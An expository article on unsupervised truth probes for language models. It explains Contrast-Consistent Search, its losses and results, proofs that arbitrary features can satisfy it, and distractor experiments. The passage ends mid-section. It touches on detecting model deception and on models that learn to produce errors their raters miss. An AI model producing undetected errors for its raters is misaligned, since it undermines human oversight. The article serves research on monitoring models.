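# Choosing the transformations a consistency-based truth probe should respect

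## How a probe can look for truth without labels

A consistency-based truth probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a statement is true from a language model's internal activity. It is trained without examples labelled true or false, and relies instead on logical constraints, such as the fact that if "Yes" is the right answer to a clear question, "No" is wrong. A researcher can therefore search the model's internal activity for a quantity that behaves as truth must when a text changes in a known way. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). Much of the later work either builds on CCS or disputes its findings.

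### Activations and probes

A language model uses a stack of layers to process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is often thousands of numbers long. The activations have to carry any information about the text that later layers need, such as grammar, topic and tone.

A probe predicts some property of a text from a language model's activations, without changing the model. The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the sum measures how far along that direction the text's activations lie. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition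 networks, and Azaria and Mitchell applied the idea to the truthfulness of language models in 2023.

Probes add little computation because they read activations the model computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Those probes learn from texts labelled harmful or harmless, and training adjusts their weights until their predictions match the labels. The same method works for truth on easy material. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards, at least on statements of the same kind.

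### Why do without labels

Labels for truth come from people, and people make mistakes. A model that imitates human text may learn common misconceptions, and a model that learns from human ratings may learn to produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Burns and his co-authors wanted a method that avoids both problems.

The difficulty grows when models outperform the people who label their data. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five annotators to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators were right about 60% of the time, while a Llama 3 model was right about 80% of the time after training on labels it had generated itself. Training the model on the annotators' answers would have taught it to do worse than it could.

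Training a probe on human labels can also lead it to find what people believe instead of what is true. A model trained on human writing plausibly represents both. The two features agree on every question that people answer correctly, so labels for those questions cannot distinguish them. Where people are wrong, the labels match the feature for human belief. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software package for this kind of probing, gives this as a reason to avoid human labels altogether in some cases.

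In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Collin Burns (2022) also argues that when a method uses no human labels, its success on questions people can check is at least some evidence about how it will do on questions they can't, because no step in it depends on a person knowing the answer. For example, nobody could label the forecasts of a future model that predicts the news far better than any person.

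Burns offers three reasons why such a search might succeed, all of them intuitions rather than results. First, truth is useful for predicting text, since a passage that has been accurate so far will probably continue to be accurate, so we might expect a capable model to represent it. Second, neural networks often represent useful features as directions, which a linear probe can read. Third, truth obeys logical relations that most features, such as sentence length or topic, do not.

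### CCS step by step

CCS starts from a list of questions, each with two mutually exclusive answers. The researcher writes out each question once with each answer to make a contrast pair. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes x⁺, "Are cats mammals? Yes", and x⁻, "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two texts is true, and the method does not require a label for which one. Other pairs of answers also work, such as "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a film review.

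The model then reads both texts, and the researcher records one activation from each, by default the last token's activation in the last layer.

**Subtracting the means.** Two things distinguish the halves of a pair. One ends in "Yes" and the other in "No"; one is true and the other false. The first difference is useless and very easy to find. A probe that detected only the word "Yes" would give opposite, fully confident scores to the two halves of every pair, just as a perfect truth probe would. Burns and colleagues therefore compute the average activation of all the "Yes" texts and subtract it from each of them, and do the same separately for the "No" texts. (They also rescale the activations, which matters less.)

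A simplified picture shows what the subtraction does. Suppose that the activation for question i with "Yes" is cᵢ + y + tᵢv. Here cᵢ stands for the content of the question, y for the word "Yes", and v for the direction in which the model represents truth, while tᵢ is +1 if "Yes" is the right answer and −1 if it is wrong. With "No" at the end, the activation is cᵢ + n − tᵢv. Subtracting the two averages leaves

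- (cᵢ − c̄) + (tᵢ − t̄)v for the "Yes" text,
- (cᵢ − c̄) − (tᵢ − t̄)v for the "No" text,

where the bars mark averages over all questions. The words y and n have gone, and truth remains.

However, truth remains after the subtraction only if tᵢ varies. If "Yes" were right for every question, tᵢ would always equal t̄ and the subtraction would remove truth along with the word. The 2022 training sets all contained equal numbers of true and false answers, but nobody can check this balance without labels, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) shows that CCS can fail without it. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained CCS probes on the model Llama 3.1 8B with proposed solutions to school mathematics problems. When every training solution was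 correct, the probes did significantly worse than with a balanced set, as the algebra predicts. When every solution was incorrect, they did about as well or better. This surprised the team and contradicts the algebra, so real activations are evidently less neatly additive than the simplified picture assumes.

**Training the probe.** The probe turns each centred activation φ into a number between 0 and 1, p = σ(θ·φ + b), where σ is the sigmoid, a function that maps any number into that range. p is meant to be the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the weights θ and the offset b to minimise the sum of two penalties, called losses, averaged over all pairs.

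The consistency loss is [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]². It is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. On its own, this loss has a trivial solution, because a probe can reach zero by outputting 0.5 for every text without learning anything.

The confidence loss is min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}², which penalises a pair unless at least one half has a probability near zero. This loss also fails alone, because a probe that classifies every text as false incurs no penalty. Each loss rules out the other's trivial solution, as a few pairs of scores show.

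| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training begins from random weights, and different starting weights can produce different probes. Burns and his co-authors trained ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss, which requires no labels. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) repeated CCS from 30 random starts on the model Llama-2-7b. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

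Schouten and Bloem also removed each loss in turn, on five datasets where CCS works well. With the confidence loss alone, accuracy stayed between 81% and 100%, close to that of the full method. With the consistency loss alone, it fell to between 60% and 70%. Accuracy did not recover when they blocked the trivial solution by other means, so the confidence loss must do more than prevent answers of 0.5. They found that it also pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. The confidence loss could work without the consistency loss because their probe had no offset b and used centred activations. Its raw scores therefore averaged zero within each half, so it could not call everything false. This result fits poorly with the usual account of CCS, which attributes the method's success to the demand for consistency.

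After training, p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) both estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes", and CCS averages them. If p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so CCS predicts "Yes".

### The top principal component

Burns and his colleagues also tried a simpler method, contrastive representation clustering by the top principal component (CRC-TPC). It uses the same contrast pairs and centring but neither of the two losses. For each pair, it subtracts the centred "No" activation from the centred "Yes" activation. In the simplified picture above, the content of the question cancels and the difference is 2(tᵢ − t̄)v, so all the differences lie along the truth direction. CRC-TPC then uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which the differences vary most, projects each difference onto it, and splits the questions into two groups at zero.

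The direction of greatest variation does not always separate true statements from false ones. On Llama-2-7b, when Schouten and Bloem took activations at the full stop instead of at the answer word, CRC-TPC scored between 51% and 56% on three datasets where the median CCS probe scored between 92% and 98%. The second or fourth principal component still classified the same statements with at least 92% accuracy.

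### Which side is "true"

Both methods sort questions into two groups but don't determine which group is "Yes". CRC-TPC has this problem because a principal component is an axis with no preferred end. CCS has it because a probe that gives 1 to every true text and 0 to every false one has zero loss, and so does a probe that gives the opposite values, as the last two rows of the table show.

For imperfect scores, the original loss distinguishes a probe from its reverse, but only because the confidence loss is smaller for lower scores. Reversing the scores (0.9, 0.2) gives (0.1, 0.8), and the total loss falls from 0.05 to 0.02. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, corrected this bias with a symmetrical version that also includes 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) in the minimum. The corrected loss is 0.02 for both pairs, and it is always the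 same for a probe and its reverse.

In their evaluations, Burns and his co-authors used the test labels to decide which end of each probe meant "true", scoring the probe both ways round and reporting the higher accuracy. They disclosed this and sketched a label-free alternative that uses conjunctions of statements. Using the labels this way puts one bit of human information back into the method. It also guarantees that no score falls below 50%, an advantage that ordinary classifiers do not have. Laurito and colleagues handle the ambiguity in their package with Platt scaling, which fits a multiplier and offset to the probe's scores, ordinarily using labelled examples.

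### The results of 2022

The original experiments used six language models and ten datasets, with tasks including classifying the sentiment of reviews, identifying the topic of news items, reading comprehension, and common-sense reasoning. The team sampled 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), balanced the labels, and trained on 60% of them. They phrased each task in 8 to 13 ways, nine on average.

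For comparison, the team used zero-shot prompting, which means asking each model the question and taking whichever answer it rated more probable. The calibrated version shifts the threshold so that half of the predictions fall on each side, which corrects a model's general preference for one answer word. A supervised probe trained on the correct labels served as a ceiling. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over datasets and phrasings.

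| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | CRC-TPC | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

The averages cover five of the six models, leaving out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat calibrated prompting by four points on average, mostly because of T5, but did worse than it on RoBERTa. Its average score was a little under two thirds of the way from chance to the supervised ceiling. GPT-J had the lowest CCS score and was the only one of the six with the left-to-right design that current chatbots use.

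Further tests suggested that CCS was reading something other than the model's outputs. When a string of absurdly wrong answers preceded each question, UnifiedQA's prompted accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix of correct answers had much the same effect on the outputs, so it is unclear whether the false answers or just the strangeness of the prompt misled the model. Probes also worked on tasks they were not trained on. Those trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

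The 70.1% for CRC-TPC has drawn the most comment. It is 1.1 points below CCS, and Burns and colleagues put the standard error of such an average at up to 0.8 points. They took the closeness as a sign that truth is a salient feature, meaning one that accounts for much of the variation in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues, following an observation by Scott Emmons, attribute much of the result to the contrast pairs and suggest that the consistency loss may contribute little. The two readings are compatible, and the ablations on Llama-2-7b support the second. If the second is right, most of the method's information about truth comes from its first step, choosing which two texts to pair.

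CCS is no longer the strongest label-free method. Wen and co-workers compared it with their Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On Llama 3 models, the newer method scored 77.0% against 67.0% for CCS on checking mathematical solutions, 90.9% against 63.0% on a test of common misconceptions, and 68.0% against 53.0% on judging which of two replies is better. The CCS scores came from the best layer and the better of the two signs. But researchers still use CCS and CRC-TPC as reference methods, and because both have so few parts, it is comparatively easy to see what goes wrong in them.

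### The bet behind the method

As Burns and his co-authors state explicitly, CCS assumes that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy. If so, a search for those properties will mostly find truth. This is not mathematically guaranteed, and Farquhar's team proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. Whether the assumption holds depends on which features models represent and how strongly.

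Burns's essay discusses the most worrying alternative to a truth feature, which is a feature for what a human would say. He guessed that the language models of 2022 represented roughly that and nothing closer to a belief of their own. Like truth, such a feature flips when "Yes" is replaced by "No", and its probabilities can be just as close to 0 or 1, so CCS cannot tell the two apart. Burns expected few such truth-like features, and he proposed to separate them with further conditions that also need no labels. One was to include questions too hard for any person. On those questions, a feature for human opinion should be near 0.5, while a feature for what a more capable model believes could still be close to 0 or 1.

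## What a transformation must change and what it must leave alone

Burns expected few features in a language model to behave like truth. The number of such features depends on the relations a probe must satisfy, and those relations come from the transformations a researcher chooses.

A transformation is a rule that turns one text into another. Let v(x) be 1 if the statement x is true and 0 if it is false, and let T(x) be the transformed statement. A transformation can affect truth in three useful ways.

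- It preserves truth if v(T(x)) = v(x). Rewording "Dolphins are birds" as "A dolphin is a bird" leaves the statement false.
- It reverses truth if v(T(x)) = 1 − v(x). "Dolphins are not birds" is true.
- It bounds truth if v(T(x)) ≤ v(x). Adding another claim with "and" can make a true statement false, but it can't make a false one true.

In each case the researcher can require a probe's scores to obey the same relation without knowing whether x is true. Other properties of the text, called nuisance features here, may obey it too. A nuisance feature that obeys it on every text in the dataset is a surviving feature, and a probe for it satisfies the relation as well as a probe for truth does. For a transformation to be useful, the researcher must therefore know its effect on truth for every text in the dataset, and the nuisance features that the model represents must respond to it differently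 than truth does.

The table applies two transformations to "Dolphins are birds". Inserting "not" reverses the sentence's truth value, while changing the word order to "Birds, dolphins are" preserves it.

| Feature | Original | With "not" | Reordered | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | no | yes | no | both |
| It is about animals | yes | yes | yes | reordering only |
| It has normal word order | yes | yes | no | neither |
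| It contains "not" | no | yes | no | both |
| Most people would agree with it | no | yes | no | both |

Negating a statement changes its truth but not its topic, so negation can rule out topic as the feature a probe tracks. Reordering can't do this because it changes neither. In general, a transformation that preserves a text's meaning can't rule out a constant score or any feature that depends only on meaning. This is why CCS starts from pairs of statements that differ in truth.

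*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that, in layers 4 to 10, the probes that separated true from false simple affirmative statements well had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0 means a perfectly reversed ranking.) The simplest explanation is that these probes track whether the statement would be true without the "not". That feature agrees with truth on every affirmative statement, so adding more labeled affirmative statements can't distinguish the two. Pairing a statement with its negation can, because negation changes the statement's truth but not this feature. Probes from the middle layers classified negated statements accurately.

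### Three ways to choose badly

A transformation can fail because a nuisance feature satisfies the same relation as truth, because the transformation changes the truth value, or because it adds a conspicuous feature.

Rewording a sentence often leaves unchanged other features that a probe could mistake for truth. For example, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses software that rearranges sentences into the word order of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character. This keeps the content of a sentence while changing almost every surface statistic. A probe that must give the same score before and after can't rely on word order, but it can still rely on topic or popular opinion. Even a transformation that reverses truth may fail to rule out alternatives very close to truth. Kaarel Hänni points out that any function symmetrical about the point (½, ½) turns one solution of the CCS constraints into another.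 For instance, replacing p with p³/(p³ + (1 − p)³) moves 0.6 to 0.77 and 0.4 to 0.23. The new scores still add up to one, so we can't use consistency to determine whether a score of 0.77 represents a 77% probability.

A transformation meant to preserve truth can easily change it when a statement depends on who is speaking, where or when. "Paris is in France" stays true whoever says it, but "I am in Paris" may become false with a different speaker, and "The election is next year" can become false if the date in the prompt changes. A consistency loss then penalises a probe for correctly scoring the two versions differently. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the two scores, and truth actually changes in 5% of the pairs. A perfect truth probe, which scores true statements 1 and false ones 0, has an average loss of 0.05. A probe that detects whether a statement mentions a city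 has a loss of zero if the transformation leaves the city in place, so even a few bad pairs can make a nuisance feature score better than truth on this loss.

Statements with no clear truth value cause similar trouble. Burns and colleagues restrict negation consistency to clear-cut questions. One of Hänni's example pairs is "Utilitarianism is incorrect" and "Utilitarianism is correct". Some philosophers hold that moral theories are neither true nor false. On that view, neither statement is true, so the two probabilities shouldn't add up to one. Canavan and colleagues tested for this problem by mixing solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to happen. They wanted confident scores for the mathematics and intermediate ones for the politics, but the confidence loss in CCS rewards extreme scores for both.

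The transformation that creates a contrast pair adds the marks "Yes" and "No", which is why *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) counts at least two directions that satisfy the CCS loss. An added mark is most dangerous when the transformation reverses truth, because the mark, like truth, is then present in only one half of each pair. When the transformation preserves truth, the probe must give both versions the same score, which rules out a probe that detects the mark. A probe for Yoda's word order, for example, would score the two versions differently. The odd wording can still do harm if the model represents truth less well in strange text, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* argues that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance to training text.

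Subtracting the mean of each half removes a mark completely only if the mark has the same effect on every activation. The word "Yes" at the end of a fixed template nearly meets this condition. The word "not" can fall in different places in different sentences, and subtraction then removes only its average effect.

### Any property of the questions can survive

Negation is a weaker test than the table of dolphins suggests. Adding "not" to a sentence doesn't change its topic, so a probe that reads only topic breaks the relation. But a probe can satisfy the relation by combining topic with the answer word. For example, it could detect texts that end in "Yes" when the question is about an animal and in "No" when the question is about something else. Exactly one text in each contrast pair has this feature, so the probe would be perfectly consistent and confident while sorting the questions by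 topic.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the same trick works for any yes-or-no property whatever. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Their first theorem states that the probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) has the lowest possible CCS loss, and that its prediction for each question is h(q). The proof is a substitution:

- Consistency loss: [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0.
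- Confidence loss: min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0, because one of the two numbers is 0.
- Averaged prediction: ½[h(q) + (1 − (1 − h(q)))] = h(q).

The proof does not depend on what h means, so h could stand for "the answer is Yes", "the question has an even number of letters", or the result of a coin toss.

Centring doesn't help much. The combined feature is the product sᵢe, where sᵢ is +1 if question i has the property and −1 if it doesn't, and e is +1 for the answer "Yes" and −1 for "No". If half of the questions have the property, the product averages zero over the "Yes" texts and over the "No" texts, so subtracting the averages leaves it unchanged. The truth of a text has the same form, tᵢe, where tᵢ again stands for the right answer, so a subtraction over the whole dataset that removed every product of this kind would remove truth too. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* tries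 to avoid this problem by sorting the pairs into clusters and centring each cluster separately. If all the questions in a cluster share the same sᵢ, the product is constant across the cluster's "Yes" texts and across its "No" texts, so centring removes it. Truth remains as long as the right answer is "Yes" for some questions in the cluster and "No" for others.

The first theorem describes a probe that outputs exactly 0 or 1, values a sigmoid can approach but never reach. A second theorem, which covers probes with intermediate scores, shows that any probe can be turned into a probe for any other yes-or-no property g without changing its loss, provided the loss uses the symmetrical version of the confidence term.

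To build the new probe, go through the questions one at a time. If the old probe's prediction already matches g(q), keep both scores. If it doesn't, replace each score with one minus itself. Writing a and b for the scores of the two halves, we can check what the replacement does:

- The consistency loss is (a + b − 1)² before and (1 − a − b)² after, which is the same number.
- The symmetrical confidence loss is the square of the smallest of a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b. The replacement only reorders these four numbers.
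- The averaged prediction changes from ½(a + 1 − b) to ½(1 − a + b), which is one minus the old value. The answer therefore switches between "Yes" and "No". (An average of exactly 0.5 is an exception, because its reverse is also 0.5.)

In the example below, changing only the last question turns a fairly good truth probe into a probe for whether the question is about an animal.

| Question | Truth probe (a, b) | Loss | Animal probe (a, b) | Loss |
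|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Is Paris in France? | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.02 |

A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found truth. Farquhar and his co-authors compare this to an earlier finding by Locatello and colleagues that the separate factors behind a dataset seemingly cannot be identified without supervision.

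### What a linear probe can express

Farquhar's team acknowledges that the theorems show only that these probes exist, not that training would find them or even that a linear probe could express them. The animal probe in the table needs the right scores for each question, and a single direction in activation space may not produce them.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) works out what CCS requires of a linear probe. The weights define a flat boundary that must separate propositions from their negations, and the size of the weights affects only the confidence. If a direction puts the two halves of every pair on opposite sides of zero, scaling up the weights pushes every score towards 0 or 1 and brings the loss as close to zero as we like. In the limit, all such directions are equally good solutions, whatever property they track.

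The number of properties with such a direction depends partly on the amount of data. The problem is under-constrained when there are fewer texts than numbers in each activation. For example, 600 questions in a single wording give 1,200 texts, one with "Yes" and one with "No" for each question. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, and the activations are linearly independent except where centring ties them together, a linear probe can fit any list of 600 answers except all "Yes" or all "No". It can't fit those two because centring gives the raw scores the same average over the "Yes" texts as over the "No" texts. Burns and colleagues trained on all the wordings of a dataset together, usually about 5,400 pairs, so their probes had much less freedom.

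A probe that fits an arbitrary list of answers would also fail on new questions, since the list has no pattern to extend. The coin-toss property therefore matters little in practice. A property that the model actually represents, such as topic or a character's opinion, is a more serious problem because a probe for it keeps working on new questions. Which surviving property a probe learns depends on factors the theorems don't cover, such as the prompt, the model and the training procedure. The probe often learns the most conspicuous one, as Canavan and colleagues found again on Llama 3.1 in 2026.

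Other researchers had reached similar conclusions without the theorems. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argued that methods like CCS are unlikely to succeed for conceptual reasons, even if language models do have beliefs. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann argued that a consistent feature isn't guaranteed to be truth just because knowledge is consistent, and they found cases in which CCS learned features uncorrelated with truth. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Fabien Roger, who built several different probes that all had low CCS loss and high accuracy. His result is milder, but it shows that low loss does not identify a unique probe, even among accurate ones.

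### Counting the survivors

To see how much each relation contributes, suppose we write one contrast pair for each of eight unrelated yes-or-no questions. The resulting 16 texts can be labeled true or false in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways. Negation consistency requires the two halves of every pair to have opposite labels, which leaves one free choice per question, or 2⁸ = 256 labelings. One of these is correct, one is its exact reverse, and the other 254 are right about some of the questions and wrong about the rest.

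If we phrase each of the eight questions in three ways, we get 24 contrast pairs, and negation consistency alone allows 2²⁴ labelings, about 16.8 million. Also requiring every wording of a question to have the same answer brings the number back to 2⁸, or 256.

| Questions | Wordings of each | Relations required | Labelings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | none | 65,536 |
| 8 | 1 | halves of each pair differ | 256 |
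| 8 | 3 | halves of each pair differ | 16,777,216 |
| 8 | 3 | halves differ and wordings agree | 256 |

Requiring agreement between wordings removes over 99.99% of the labelings, but only those that the extra wordings made possible. The 256 that remain are the same properties of the questions as before, and adding more wordings will never reduce that number. Rewording can still help, because a probe might otherwise learn a feature tied to one phrasing.

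To reduce the number of possible labelings further, the researcher needs relations between different questions. If logic guarantees that two questions have the same answer, or that they have opposite answers, the number halves from 256 to 128. Seven such links that connect all eight questions would leave only the truth and its reverse. But logic doesn't connect "Are cats mammals?" with "Is Paris in France?", and nobody could tell whether their answers match without knowing the answers. If the eight questions fall into three unconnected groups, these links leave at least 2³ = 8 labelings, because each group can be reversed on its own.

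These counts treat every labeling as equally available to a probe, but most of the 256 probably correspond to nothing the model represents. The few that do matter far more than the total. A wrong labeling can also appear fairly accurate on a small test. The 2022 evaluations scored a labeling both as given and with every answer flipped, then kept the better score. Scored this way, a labeling drawn at random from the 256 averages 64%. With 400 test questions, the average would be about 52%.

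### Finding a concept by its relations

Hänni, writing for a team of six, turned the idea behind CCS into a general recipe that resembles Ramsification, a procedure in philosophy. Suppose a theory makes several claims using undefined words such as "electron" and "charge", for example that electrons have charge and cause lightning. Ramsification takes the words to mean whatever makes as many of the claims as possible true. CCS does the same with truth. Its "theory" consists of the demands for consistency and confidence, and it treats the feature that best meets them as truth.

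The recipe has four steps:

1. List the relations that the concept should satisfy. Many of them are equations between its values on a small group of related texts, which Hänni calls a contrast tuple. A contrast pair is a tuple of two.
2. Turn each relation into a loss. If the equation can be written as r = 0, the loss is r² added up over all the tuples. For negation, r = 1 − p(x) − p(not x).
3. Add up the losses, with a weight for the importance of each relation, and search the model for the feature with the lowest total.
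4. Ask whether anything at least as natural as the intended concept could also have a low total. If so, add a relation that the concept satisfies and the rival breaks.

The last step is another form of the criterion for a useful transformation. For truth, the added relations could come from the rules of logic.

Ordinary training with labels is a special case of the recipe, in which each labelled text is a one-element tuple with its own equation. Hänni therefore places unsupervised and supervised probing on a spectrum, measured by the number of relations. If a few relations are enough to find a concept, the concept must be very natural for the model. In the example of eight questions, eight labels would identify the truth directly, but someone would have to know all the answers.

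Hänni worries most that some contrived meaning will probably always fit the relations very well. He proposes searching only among features the model has learned, assuming that a model trained to do useful things mostly learns reasonable concepts. This would exclude the coin-toss property. But researchers had no complete list of a model's features, so he expected them in practice to search through every direction in a layer, most of which are not features in his sense. To compensate, he suggests penalizing complicated probes.

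Restricting the search to natural features doesn't solve the problem either. Hänni gives the example of searching for a model's preferences using the rule that a gamble's value is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. The expected amount of money and the expected number of rainy days also obey this rule. He recognised this limitation and thought prompts or further training might be needed to make the right quantity stand out.

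Adding relations can also be a mistake. Each one assumes something about how the model organises its concepts, and if the model's representation of truth breaks a rule of logic, a search that requires the rule may find nothing. With too few relations, the search will find something other than that representation. When Hänni wrote, his team had not yet run the new experiments he proposed, so the framework was a research plan, not evidence that the approach works.

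Farquhar and colleagues doubt that extra relations would be enough. They expect these relations to remove crude rivals, such as a random word at the end of each prompt, but not the beliefs of people whom the model can imitate, because those beliefs can be as consistent as truth. Burns expected few such features, but Farquhar's team expects many, since a model that predicts internet text would predict it better by representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Both sides reason from what would be useful to a model, and neither had counted the features in a real one.

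## Why the probe picks the most conspicuous remaining feature

When several features obey the relations a researcher has chosen, a probe usually learns the most salient one, meaning the one that accounts for the most variation in the activations. CRC-TPC is designed to find the direction in which the differences within contrast pairs vary most. The losses in CCS favour the same directions, though CCS does not explicitly search for them.

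*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* explains why by splitting up the variance. Let X be the position of a centred "Yes" activation along some direction, and Y the position of the matching "No" activation. Both average zero over the dataset, so

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY).

The first two terms are large when both halves of a pair lie far from zero, which makes the probe confident. The last term adds to the total when the halves lie on opposite sides of zero, which makes the probe consistent. A direction along which the differences vary a lot therefore tends to do well on both CCS losses.

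Training adds to this preference. Suppose two directions both put the halves of every pair on opposite sides of zero, one at a distance of 1 and the other at a distance of 3. With a weight of 1, a probe along the narrower direction gives scores of 0.27 and 0.73, for a loss of 0.07. Along the wider direction, the scores are 0.05 and 0.95, for a loss of 0.002. Larger weights would bring either loss close to zero, but training runs for a limited number of steps and makes faster progress along the wider direction.

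### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when a salient feature has nothing to do with the question. They used IMDb, a dataset of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters. Their standard prompt gave a review and ended by stating that its sentiment was "positive" or "negative". The modified prompt added a full stop after this answer, then "Banana" for a randomly chosen half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. Both texts in a contrast pair ended with the same word.

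The team took the last token's activation from layer 30 of 80, so in the modified prompts they read the model's state at the end of the random word. They trained each method from 50 random seeds and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss. Besides testing CCS and CRC-TPC, they used the standard k-means algorithm to sort the differences into two clusters.

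With the standard prompt, all three methods classified the reviews well. With the modified prompt, their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%). CRC-TPC and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. The CCS results depended on the seed. Many probes identified the random word 100% of the time, while others found neither the word nor the sentiment. A supervised probe could still read the sentiment, so the activations still contained it.

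The effect was weaker in some other tests. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose the topic of a text, Chinchilla's top principal component separated the right answers and the second separated the random words. So CRC-TPC and k-means did well on the real task, while CCS found the topic with some seeds and the random word with others. T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions, was also less affected, though CCS still sometimes learned the random word. Farquhar's team suspects that the extra training made the right answer easier to recover. The original T5 behaved like Chinchilla on the film reviews, at lower accuracy. On DBpedia, its label-free probes found nothing useful, although a supervised probe could solve the task, so truth can also be too weak a feature for these methods to find even without an added distraction.

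The random words are a deliberately crude test, and the team doubts that a real dataset would contain anything so drastic. But the experiment shows clearly that a label-free probe can pick another feature instead of truth when that feature is more conspicuous.

### Why the word does not cancel

The result is puzzling at first because both halves of a contrast pair contain the same random word, so subtracting one activation from the other should remove it. A probe that only detected "Banana" would also give both halves the same score, which the consistency loss would penalise heavily.

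Some algebra shows how the word can survive. Let s be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let τ be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. Leaving out the rest of the review's content, which cancels, we can write the activations as

- a + bs + cτ + ds for the text that says "positive",
- −a + bs − cτ − ds for the text that says "negative".

The vector a represents the answer word, b the random word, and c whether the text is true. The vector d represents an interaction between the random word and the answer. It has a plus sign in texts that end with "positive. Banana" or "negative. Shed", and a minus sign in the other two combinations.

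If s and τ both average zero, centring removes a from one half and −a from the other. The difference between the halves is then

(bs + cτ + ds) − (bs − cτ − ds) = 2cτ + 2ds.

The term bs cancels, as it should, however large b is. The random word remains only through d, its interaction with the answer.

Now suppose that c and d are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 3. There are four possible differences.

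| Review | Random word | Difference along c | Difference along d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | 2 | 6 |
| Positive | Shed | 2 | −6 |
| Negative | Banana | −2 | 6 |
| Negative | Shed | −2 | −6 |

The variance is 4 along c and 36 along d, so CRC-TPC chooses d and sorts the reviews by their random word. Each group contains as many positive reviews as negative ones, so accuracy on sentiment falls to exactly 50%. If d had a length of 0.5, the variance along it would be 1, and CRC-TPC would choose c, the truth direction.

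A CCS probe can also follow d, because the interaction reverses sign when the answer changes. Its scores for the two halves are opposite, so they satisfy the consistency loss, and its combined prediction for each question is "Banana" or "Shed". Farquhar's first theorem describes this kind of probe, with the random word as the arbitrary property.

A conspicuous feature is harmless to consistency-based probes if it affects both halves of each pair equally, but one that changes how the model represents the answer can mislead them, even if that change is small compared with the feature's total effect.

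### Do models represent such combinations?

The explanation works only if d isn't zero. If a model added one vector for the random word and another for the answer, there would be no interaction, and d would be zero. The property that d represents is an "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when either the answer is "positive" or the random word is "Shed", but not both.

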